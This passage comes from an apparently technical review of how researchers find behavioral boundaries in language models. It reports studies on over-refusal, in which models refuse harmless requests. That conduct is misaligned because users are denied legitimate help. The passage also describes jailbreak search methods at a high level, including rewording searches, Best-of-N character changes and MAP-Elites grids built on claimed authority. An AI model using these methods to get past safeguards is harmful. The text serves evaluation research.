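| SECA | A model rewords the question, and the best versions survive | 61% |
| SRA | Appends up to three tokens | 64% |

Rewording whole questions worked better than replacing single words, but the comparison isn't entirely even. AutoDAN ran without its genetic search, which is normally central to it. The two word-replacement methods generate thousands of candidates, so during the search they used embedding similarity as a low-compute substitute for the equivalence check. SRA leaves the question's wording intact, so it explores a different neighborhood from the others.

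A search's objective might also affect which failures it finds. Sharma and colleagues ran SECA with two objectives, each on a different group of models. When SECA aimed for "Unable to answer", 56% of the failures involved refusing, hedging or claiming to lack information, compared with 23% when it followed the judge's score. They expected many such failures from the methods that aimed for that string. But most of the difference seems to come from the models, because PAIR, which followed the judge's score on both groups, showed a similar drop from 44% to 23%. The gap of about 12 percentage points between SECA and PAIR on the first group is a better guide to the effect of the objective.

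The search gives an upper bound on worst-case faithfulness, although the researchers describe their aim as finding a lower bound on faithfulness. A better search might find harmful rewordings of questions that this one failed to flip, so if the judge's labels are right, GPT-5-mini's worst-case faithfulness on that dataset is at most 22%. Its faithfulness on the questions people ordinarily ask could be much higher.

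### Searching for undecided behavior

Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Boundary Evaluation uses a procedure called Skill-Guided Boundary Search to find prompts that a model passes about half the time. These prompts give the most information about the model's ability. With the method's logistic curve, the information from one run is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. That is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at 0.05 or 0.95, where estimating the model's ability equally precisely would take about five times as many runs.

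Each test prompt combines a plain request with up to three modifications, called skills. For example, one prompt in the test of needless refusals starts as a question about sharpening a kitchen knife. A language model rewrites it with alarming vocabulary and technical jargon to ask how to put "a lethal edge on a blade". The other tests cover refusing harmful requests, following formatting constraints, and keeping to a correct answer when a user pushes back. There are too many combinations to try them all. For harmful requests alone, 397 modifications give about ten million sets of three, each applicable to any of 875 requests.

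The search chooses combinations of a request and modifications by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing trials between options that have worked well and options that are still uncertain. The program keeps a probability distribution for how useful each request is likely to be. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution and picks the request with the highest draw. Requests with good results are usually picked, but little-tested ones are sometimes picked because their distributions are wide. The program then chooses how many modifications to add and selects them by Thompson sampling too.

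It runs the resulting prompt on the target model 14 times. If the pass rate is far from 0.5, usually meaning outside 0.3 to 0.7, it gives the prompt a reward of zero and moves on. Otherwise it adds 26 runs, for a total of 40, and computes the reward

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

where p̂ is the measured pass rate. This is the same measure of closeness to the boundary that Huang and Zhang used, and it equals 0.8 at a pass rate of 0.4 or 0.6. The program usually keeps prompts between 0.4 and 0.6, a narrower band than the 0.20 to 0.80 that Wang and colleagues use to select their reference prompts.

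The reward then updates the distributions. Each request starts with a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution, whose mean is 0.3. A reward of r adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second, so a first reward of 1 raises the mean to 0.65. The modifications share the credit. The program becomes more likely to add another modification next time if the prompt was too easy, and to use one fewer if it was too hard. The search ends when it has found 50 prompts, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without finding a new one.

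### Comparing boundaries across models

Each search finds different prompts for different models, so a pass rate near 50% on each model's own set doesn't show which model is stronger. To compare models, Wang and colleagues put all the prompts on one difficulty scale. For each of the four tests, they generated 500 random combinations and ran nine reference models on them, with up to 40 trials per model and prompt. They kept the prompts that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 per test.

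They then fitted the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and uses the logistic curve σ(θ − β) described earlier. All the prompts share one scale of difficulty β, so models' boundaries can be compared by their abilities θ. On refusing harmful requests, granite-4.1-8b has an estimated ability of 0.30 and phi-4 has 2.26. On a prompt that granite handles safely half the time, the Rasch model predicts that phi-4 will do so about 88% of the time, since σ(2.26 − 0.30) ≈ 0.88.

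To test the search, the researchers ran it separately on each reference model and then had all nine models answer the prompts it found. Stronger models received harder prompts. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its prompts was 0.90 to 0.97 across the four tests. It was still 0.82 to 0.97 when they estimated each prompt's difficulty without the answers of the model it was found for.

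The scale is less accurate for individual prompts. Its predicted pass rates typically missed the measured ones by 0.14 to 0.34, while sampling error at 40 trials is about 0.08. The largest discrepancy was for a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests. The search had selected prompts that this model passed about half the time, but the scale predicted an average pass rate of 83%. A single difficulty number evidently doesn't fully capture how particular models respond to particular prompts. More flexible formulas predicted unseen results worse in three of the four tests.

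A new model may also fall outside the range of the reference models, as happened in seven of 20 combinations of model and test. When this happens, the program searches for about 50 new prompts near that model's boundary and runs the nine reference models on them to set their difficulty. This takes 18,000 responses (50 prompts × 9 models × 40 responses each), in addition to the search. For Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests, the extra prompts lowered the estimated ability from 3.60 to 3.28.

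It isn't clear how much more efficient this search is than its alternatives. Wang and colleagues contrast it with h4rm3l, which combines jailbreak techniques in a similar way but maximizes the success rate, and with Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity method. They didn't run either one. Instead, they compared the searched prompts with a set that the nine models together passed about half the time. The searched prompts were much better matched to each target, but this doesn't show how many queries the search saves. Random combination was already fairly productive, since 37 to 83% of the random prompts fell between 0.20 and 0.80 for at least one reference model.

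The results also don't measure how far a particular prompt is from a boundary, that is, how small an edit would change the model's behavior on it. The search moves freely between requests, so it only locates the model on a scale of difficulty.

### Bisection

If an investigator has an unflipped prompt and a flipped one, bisection can find a boundary between them with few evaluations. Suppose eight edits, applied in order, turn the first prompt into the second. The investigator tests the version with four edits. If it has flipped, there is a boundary in the first four edits; otherwise, there is one in the last four. Testing the middle of that half narrows the search to two edits, and a third test narrows it to one. A path of n edits takes about log₂ n evaluations, so 1,000 edits would need ten.

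If each evaluation is correct, this search always ends with two adjacent prompts that produce different behavior. The remaining stretch always has the original behavior at one end and the new behavior at the other, so the behavior must change somewhere between them. It may also change elsewhere. In the table, A is the original behavior and B is the new one.

| Edits applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
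|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Three changes | A | A | B | A | A | A | B | B | B |

In both rows, bisection tests the prompts with four, six and five edits, gets A, B and A, and locates a flip at the sixth edit. In the lower row, however, the behavior first changes after only two edits. Testing all seven intermediate prompts would reveal this earlier change, but at 40 runs per prompt, that takes 280 responses instead of 120.

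Even when behavior changes only once along the path, that flip may not be the nearest one to the original prompt. Eight independent edits can combine in 256 ways, and a single path visits only nine of them. If the behavior flips at the sixth edit, that edit might be enough on its own, which would put the boundary one edit away instead of six. Or it might work only with some of the earlier edits, in which case it isn't the sole cause. To check, the investigator can undo the first five edits one at a time, restoring an edit only if the flip disappears without it. This takes five more evaluations and often finds a closer flip, though not necessarily the closest.

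The prompt halfway between two sensible ones may be ungrammatical or contradictory, and a change in the model's behavior there might only be due to that flaw. Outputs also vary randomly, so a prompt can be placed on the wrong side of the boundary. A single such error sends the search into the wrong half, and these errors are most likely close to the boundary.

Methods for following a boundary using only a model's decisions were used earlier with images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model misclassifies. It moves toward the original image in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. The final images differed from the originals about as little as those found by attacks that use gradients. However, the attack can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to the review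 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

Later image attacks compared directions of change by using bisection to find where each crossed the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) points out that, to choose between two directions, it is enough to test both at the same distance and keep the one that changes the model's decision, if only one does. The same shortcut could work for prompts. Given two sequences of eight edits that both end in a flip, an investigator could test each after four edits and continue with whichever has flipped. This takes two evaluations instead of the six needed to bisect both, but it can pick the wrong sequence if behavior switches back and forth.

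### Query costs and local optima

The costs of these procedures are hard to compare directly, because they use different kinds of access and produce different results.

| Procedure | Information used | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECA | Token probabilities | Up to 270 scored rewordings per question, plus equivalence checks | A rewording that makes a wrong answer more likely |
| Skill-Guided Boundary Search | Responses | 2,000 to 40,000 responses for 50 prompts | Prompts with pass rates near 0.5 |
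| Bisection over eight edits | Responses | 120 responses, at 40 per prompt | Two adjacent prompts that behave differently |
| Boundary Attack | Final decisions | Up to hundreds of thousands of steps | A small change that alters an image's label |

Bisection takes few queries partly because it starts with a flipped prompt, which another search may have spent hundreds of queries finding. SECA saves queries by reading the model's probabilities, which can reveal a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 that 40 sampled responses would almost certainly miss. A search that uses only responses has little to guide it when the starting prompt is far from the boundary. Skill-Guided Boundary Search partly avoids this problem by recording whether each rejected prompt was too easy or too hard.

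Any of these searches can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that scores higher than everything the search tries next but not everything in the neighborhood. SECA is especially prone to this because it discards every rewording that doesn't improve on the best score so far, even one that scores only slightly lower and would lead to a much more damaging rewording. Keeping three candidates helps only a little, since all three may come from the same earlier rewording.

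Sharma and colleagues' results show that one search can miss failures that another finds. The judge-guided version of SECA beat PAIR in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but PAIR did better in the other four. In one of those four, GPT-5-chat answered every original question faithfully, and PAIR flipped 24% of the answers while SECA flipped 10%. PAIR must therefore have succeeded where SECA failed on at least 14% of the questions.

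Skill-Guided Boundary Search is less likely to get stuck on one prompt, but early luck can still influence what it finds. It has at most 1,000 rounds to explore between 823 and 1,500 requests, so it can try most of them only once, if at all. A request that happens to do well early gets more trials, so the final 50 prompts may overrepresent it.

Restarting a search with different random choices reduces this risk, as does running several kinds of search on the same prompt. If the searches all measure distance in the same way, the closest confirmed flip from any of them gives the best upper limit on the distance to the nearest flip.

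## Telling a real change in behavior from noise

A search often ends with two neighboring prompts on which a model seems to behave differently. Even if the prompts mean the same thing, the difference may not be real. The responses may differ only because of random sampling, the judge may have mislabeled some of them, or the investigator may have picked the most extreme of many noisy results.

### Sampling error

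If a model shows a behavior with probability p, an estimate of p from n independent runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.08 for 40 runs, and halving it takes four times as many runs. The difference between two prompts' estimates includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large when both rates are near 0.5. The last column of the table shows how far apart the two estimates must be for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

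| Runs per prompt | Standard error of one rate | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.07 |

If a model complies on 19 of 40 runs with one prompt and 26 of 40 with another, the estimated compliance rates fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but chance alone could easily explain the gap.

The best way to spend a fixed number of runs depends on the question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A neighborhood has both. For an average over m randomly chosen neighbors with k runs each, the variance is

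V₁/m + V₂/(mk),

where V₁ is the variance of the true rates between neighbors and V₂ is the average variance between runs on the same neighbor. Take the earlier example of 1,000 rewordings, of which 900 rarely cause a failure and the other 100 often do. Running 400 of them once each estimates the average failure rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. Running ten of them 40 times each uses the same number of responses, but the standard error is about five points. However, confirming a flip still requires many runs on the same two prompts.

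Comparing results question by question also makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant when only their averages are compared. According to Wang, pairing the results by problem typically lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing also suits comparisons of original and reworded questions, because a question that is hard in one wording is usually hard in another.

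### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still get different responses, so one run per prompt may not be enough. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different responses when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

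The cause is rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a server changes this order depending on how many requests it is handling. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the response then follows from a different token. Software that kept the order fixed gave 1,000 identical responses, but took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model.

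Hardware and number formats can also change a model's responses. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts in two common 16-bit formats in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, and 49 to 100% of the responses differed, depending on the model and task. For one model with three billion parameters, the answers to 19% of school mathematics problems changed between right and wrong. In a smaller model, the scores of the top two tokens were typically only 0.00001 apart where responses diverged, compared with 5.9 in a matched group of responses that stayed the same. But many of the differences had no practical effect. On HumanEval, the three-billion-parameter model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26% of problems, but its programs had the same test outcome for 98%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12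 hardware and batch settings and found that using 32-bit numbers leaves almost no variation between machines.

Even perfectly repeatable greedy decoding wouldn't show how large a change is. If an edit lowers the probability of answering "yes" from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer switches from "yes" to "no", but the rate of "yes" answers under ordinary sampling barely changes. The switch matters for a system that decodes greedily, but it is weak evidence that the edit affected the model much.

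### Judge errors

Suppose a judge wrongly reports a behavior in a share a of the responses that lack it, and misses it in a share b of those that have it. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p).

If a and b are the same for both prompts, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. The judge's errors then make a real change look smaller, but they don't create a false one. An edit can create a false one if it changes the style of the responses in a way that changes the judge's error rates. Suppose a model complies 10% of the time on both prompts, and the judge catches every compliant response but also wrongly flags 5% of plain refusals and 25% of wordy ones as compliant. If the edit makes the refusals wordy, the measured rate rises from 14.5% to 32.5%. Extra runs would make this false difference look more certain.

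There is evidence that judges make many errors of this kind in jailbreaking research. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses to attacks after an automated judge had labeled those responses harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, although its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. They might do better on unfiltered responses, because the researchers had left out everything the first judge considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals.

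The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the judge is to flag a harmless response by mistake. Standard practice is to count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response. Best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in a request and samples a response each time, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in these tests. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then 1,000 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 10,000 are almost certain to. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful.

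The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that an attack worked. Using several judges helped less, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

### Selecting the most extreme result

Searching many prompts can produce a false flip even with a perfect judge. Suppose a prompt has 100 neighbors, and the model shows some behavior 10% of the time on every one of them, so there is no boundary to find. An investigator runs each neighbor ten times. The chance that a particular neighbor shows the behavior four times or more is

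1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0128,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 3 and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. The chance that at least one of the 100 neighbors does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0128)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72.

The investigator will therefore usually find a prompt that appears to raise the rate from 10% to at least 40%. A larger search makes this false increase larger. With 1,000 neighbors, there is about an 80% chance that at least one shows the behavior five or more times.

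The remedy is to retest the chosen prompt on fresh samples. If its true rate is 10%, the chance of seeing the behavior in at least 16 of 40 new runs (40%) is less than one in a million. The retest should exclude the original ten runs, because the prompt was chosen for their results. Adding the four successes from those runs to the four expected from the new ones would give 8 out of 50, or 16%, which is still too high. Retesting several candidates and reporting only the best brings back a weaker form of the problem. A simple correction is to divide the significance level by the number of candidates, so each of five candidates must pass at 1% instead of 5%. Some methods for explaining model behavior also require a minimum effect size, which excludes changes that are real but too small to matter.

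A search for undecided behavior can suffer from the same effect. In Skill-Guided Boundary Search, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.7 has about a one in ten chance of scoring 0.6 or less over 40 runs, and the program usually keeps prompts that score that close to 0.5.

### Apparent boundaries in reasoning traces

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how few apparent boundaries can reappear when retested. The researchers studied positions within a model's written reasoning rather than pairs of neighboring prompts, but the problem is similar because they first identified each position from a single run. They searched for keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively" in a small model's reasoning on 100 mathematics problems and found 541 places where it seemed to start checking its work or switching approach.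 They then cut the text just before each place and had the model continue it ten times at temperature 0.7.

In 292 of the 541 cases (54%), the behavior did not recur in any of the ten continuations. It recurred in at least eight of them in only 36 cases (6.7%), and the average rate was 17%. Some of the 541 cases were probably coincidental uses of a keyword. Others may have been real but infrequent behavior, since a behavior with a true rate of 26% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in ten runs.

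The stable cases seem to be more informative. Zhuang and colleagues used the model's activations at these places to build a steering vector, a direction they added to its activations to discourage excessive reflection. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, the model solved 42.6% of test problems when the vector came from all 541 places and 49.6% when it came from the 36 stable ones. Vectors from 36 random places gave 42.5% on average, so the improvement wasn't just due to using fewer places.

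However, choosing the stable places is also a form of selection. A place where the behavior truly recurs 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing the test, which requires the behavior in at least eight of ten continuations. The 36 stable places averaged about 90%, but that average uses the same ten continuations per place that were used to select them, so a fresh set would probably give a lower figure.

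### How much prompt sensitivity is real?

Researchers disagree about how much of the measured sensitivity to harmless edits comes from the models and how much from the scoring. *Brittlebench* is one of the broadest tests supporting the view that the models themselves are sensitive. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested eight models on the edited versions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost from the most damaging edit in each group of edits. The losses are averaged over the benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

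| Model | Typos, spacing and other word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases within each group. For Claude Opus 4.5, the six word edits lowered the score by 0.2 to 6.5 points, and by 3.2 on average. Some of the edits were also severe, since the default typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. Reasoning before answering helped Claude only a little, reducing the average drop across three of the word edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

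A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That includes small changes, such as two models with similar scores swapping places. The average rank correlation between the original and edited tests, which is 1 when the order is identical, ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and variance between versions of the same question. The variance between versions made up about half the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so they describe this share as an upper bound on the effect of the edits. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, however it was worded, would get some versions right and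 others wrong even though the wording had no effect.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They compared conventional scoring with a language-model judge that saw the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities the model gave the answer options. For questions about stories, it counted matching words, so "Fifty years" got only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years".

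On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the conventional scorer could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, rankings were already stable (0.96) and the judge made almost no difference. This suggests that the instability comes from rigid matching, not from fixed rules in general.

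The judge didn't remove all the instability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for all seven models, but that includes three proprietary models that the conventional method couldn't score. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. They gave the same mark under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall and 52% of those from GPQA.

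For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. The chance that two randomly chosen templates disagree on a question is lower, between 4.5% and 15%, depending on how evenly the 12 marks were split between right and wrong. Even on the school science questions, where Gemma 2's accuracy barely varied when the judge scored it, annotators found that 14% of the sampled questions changed between right and wrong.

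The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues didn't test typos or padding, which caused most of the large losses in *Brittlebench*. Both papers found that paraphrasing has little effect on the average accuracy of most models, although GPT-5 is an exception in *Brittlebench*.

Scoring may explain some of the *Brittlebench* results, because the scoring program accepted a multiple-choice answer only if the model put it inside a specified tag. When the prompt included worked examples, padding it with quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score roughly 20 to 25%, so many responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. In programming tasks, splitting words in the prompt led models to copy the splits into their code, producing fragments such as "i nt(numbe r)" that can't run. The code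 does fail, but that doesn't show that the models misunderstood the problem.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could run each *Brittlebench* edit several times and score the same responses with both the tag-reading program and a judge checked against human labels. Differences between the two scores would reveal scoring errors, and repeated runs of the same edit would show how much of the remaining variation is sampling noise.

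## Jailbreaking and the boundary of refusal

Developers train language models to refuse requests for seriously harmful help and to answer harmless ones. To find the boundary between these behaviors, researchers can reframe a harmful request and look for a version that the model answers, or reword a harmless one and look for a version that it refuses. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal or false refusal. Researchers need to test both kinds of request, because a model could pass tests of just one kind by always refusing or always answering.

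### Harmful and harmless neighbors

The model should also change its response when the request itself changes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of political prompts that name the same event or institution. The harmless prompt in each pair asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to persuade or advocate. Training on such pairs sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary, while the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed high.

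There is some evidence that current models decide whether to refuse based on what the user would receive, not only on the topic. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases. These edits shift the meaning of the request, so a model can be right to stop refusing.

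False refusals seem to come partly from how developers train models to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained to give a standard refusal statement followed by a reason with models trained to give only the reason. The first group refused harmless prompts more often, and single risky-looking words had more influence on how their responses began. Replacing the refusal statement with a neutral stock phrase still led to more false refusals than training on the reason alone. Repeating any fixed opening may therefore teach a model to associate certain words with refusing. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that wrongly refused prompts tend to lie close to harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

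Models now rarely refuse harmless prompts outright on the older public tests. In August 2026, Jordan ran six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from ten test collections, then repeated the ones each model refused, except for a group of clearly harmful prompts. Each model answered between 9 and 144 prompts on some repeats and refused them on others. That is at most about 2% of the roughly 7,000 prompts outside the harmful group, although the count excludes any prompts that a model answered the first time but would have refused on a repeat.

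Searching specifically for false refusals gives much higher figures. Zhang and Wang (2025), in *ORFuzz*, evolved harmless prompts toward refusal, and about 7% of the tests they generated produced a confirmed false refusal. They then assembled 1,855 prompts that tended to cause refusals in several models, and ten models refused 64% of these on average. Because these prompts were chosen for causing refusals, the 64% is a poor guide to how often users would encounter one.

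Refusal rates also vary by subject. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are compatible because a developer can set a stricter boundary in fields where it considers mistakes more dangerous.

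### Mapping failures on a grid

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a quality-diversity method called MAP-Elites to look for failures across many kinds of prompt, whereas most jailbreak searches look for a single prompt that succeeds. It divides prompts into a 25-by-25 grid. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other how much authority the user claims. GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, which determines its cell.

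The search begins with 100 prompts covering ten categories of harm. It then repeats these steps 15,000 times for each target model:

1. The program picks a filled cell at random and edits the prompt stored there.
2. GPT-5-Mini scores the edited prompt and assigns it to a cell.
3. The target model responds, and two judge models score the response in each category of harm. The highest category score becomes the prompt's harm score.
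4. The program stores the prompt if its cell is empty or holds a prompt with a lower harm score.

Munshi and colleagues count a cell as a failure if its stored prompt scores above 0.5.

| Target model | Filled cells | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells | Share of all 625 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

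The 93.9% for Llama-3-8B is the share of filled cells in which at least one prompt produced a harmful response, not the share of prompts that did. The search tried an average of 38 prompts for each cell it filled. The share also depends on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attack called PAIR filled 395 cells, and 73 of them (18.5%) scored above 0.5. The number of failing cells is easier to interpret, and MAP-Elites found twice as many as PAIR.

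The share of filled cells that count as failures, meaning they score above 0.5, can be misleading. When Munhsi and colleagues tested a defense that rewrites prompts before they reach Llama-3-8B, this share barely changed, from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the search filled only about 117 cells with the defense in place, so the number of failures fell from 370 to roughly 107.

Even the counts need retesting, because keeping the highest score in each cell also keeps the judges' worst mistakes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) suggests how large such mistakes can be. It tested Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, on different phrasings of a refusal. Each phrasing averaged a safety score of at least 0.96 out of 1, but on at least one prompt its score differed from the original refusal's by more than 0.9.

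The zero for GPT-5-Mini is the most reassuring result, since three other searches also found nothing above 0.5. However, the highest score in all four searches was exactly 0.50, which may be due to the scoring formula. Half of the score comes from the judges' yes-or-no votes and half from their stated probabilities, so it can't exceed 0.5 if neither judge votes that a response is harmful. The average of 0.47 across GPT-5-Mini's cells might therefore reflect the judges' confidence that its responses were safe, rather than the moderate harm that the paper describes.

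### Are the regions continuous?

Munshi and colleagues' maps provide only weak evidence for their conclusion that failures form extended, continuous regions, which they call basins. Two prompts in adjacent cells have similar scores for indirectness and authority, but one might be about fraud and the other about weapons, because the axes don't measure subject matter. A group of adjacent failing cells therefore doesn't show that small edits to any one prompt would keep producing harmful responses.

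The axes depend on one model's scores, which Munshi and colleagues don't report checking against people's. Their maps have horizontal bands where the harm score changes abruptly, which they interpret as thresholds in how models recognize authority. But the bands may appear because the scorer mostly gives round numbers. If it gave only multiples of 0.05, four of the 25 rows would always be empty, those starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. The last three are close to the narrow bands of low harm on the Llama-3-8B map, at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. If the scores on both axes were multiples of 0.05, they could reach only 441 of the 625 cells (71%), and the widest coverage in the paper is 72%.

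An empty cell could also mean that the search never produced a suitable prompt, or that few sensible prompts combine those two scores, so it doesn't show that the model is safe there. On GPT-OSS-20B, 398 cells are empty, so nobody can tell whether the failures on either side of a gap belong to the same region. The filled cells on that map don't look smooth either, and Munshi and colleagues note that small changes can flip the model between high and low scores. On Llama-3-8B, nearly every filled cell is a failure, so the failures would appear connected no matter how the search reached them.

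The paper assumes that behavior varies continuously over the grid, and it uses a similar assumption to argue that no smooth defense can remove these regions without also affecting safe prompts. With the constants it estimates, however, the guaranteed minimum harm score reaches zero for any prompt more than about 0.006 from the nearest safe one. No result beyond that distance could violate the guarantee, so finding no violations is a weak test of it.

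A more direct test would be to change one harmful prompt into another about the same request in small steps, running each intermediate prompt many times. If nearly all the intermediate prompts produced harmful responses, that would be evidence of a continuous region between the original two.

### Contradictory refusals of similar prompts

The refusal rate on harmless prompts doesn't show how often rewording a prompt changes whether a model refuses it. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 6,000 harmless prompts, or 5%, and the prompts form 1,000 groups of six paraphrases. The model might refuse all six prompts in 50 groups, in which case rewording never changes its decision. It could also refuse one prompt in each of 300 groups, in which case rewording changes its decision in 30% of the groups.

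Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan built the ParaGuard dataset to measure this kind of inconsistency, which they call semantic confusion (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, 2025). They took 2,000 prompts from three collections of harmless but risky-looking requests and generated five rewordings of each. After automatic filtering, about 10,000 prompts remained. They ran each prompt once on each model at temperature 0 and looked for phrases such as "sorry" or "can't" to decide whether the model had refused.

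For every refused prompt r, their program finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It compares r with each accepted prompt a using three measures, each of which increases as the prompts become more different:

- Drift is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens.
- Probability shift is the average difference in the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of each prompt.
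- Perplexity contrast is the difference in how unpredictable the model finds the two prompts overall, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The score for the pair is

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

CI(r) is the average of this score over the five accepted prompts. A model's confusion index is the average of CI(r) over all its refused prompts. Its confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with a CI(r) of at least 0.75.

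| Model | Refused prompts | Refusal rate | Confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6,670 | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 409 | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse almost equally often, but about 204 of Mistral's refusals count as confused, compared with two of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusal boundary is much less consistent.

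Most of that contrast comes from the cutoff. The two models' average confusion indexes differ by only 0.067. Mistral's average of 0.737 is just below the cutoff of 0.75, so many of its refusals score above the cutoff, while Qwen's average is more than two standard deviations below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.70 would give confusion rates of about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen, a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Anonto and colleagues chose the cutoff and the weights after trying several combinations.

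A larger problem is that the score doesn't measure contradiction directly. Contradiction is clearest when a model treats two nearly identical prompts differently, but the score increases as the prompts become less alike. The program also requires no minimum similarity for the five accepted prompts. If a model refuses all six versions of a request, the program compares them with accepted prompts from other groups and can still report confusion. This might partly explain Llama 2's high scores, because it refuses 62% of the prompts, leaving fewer similar accepted prompts for comparison.

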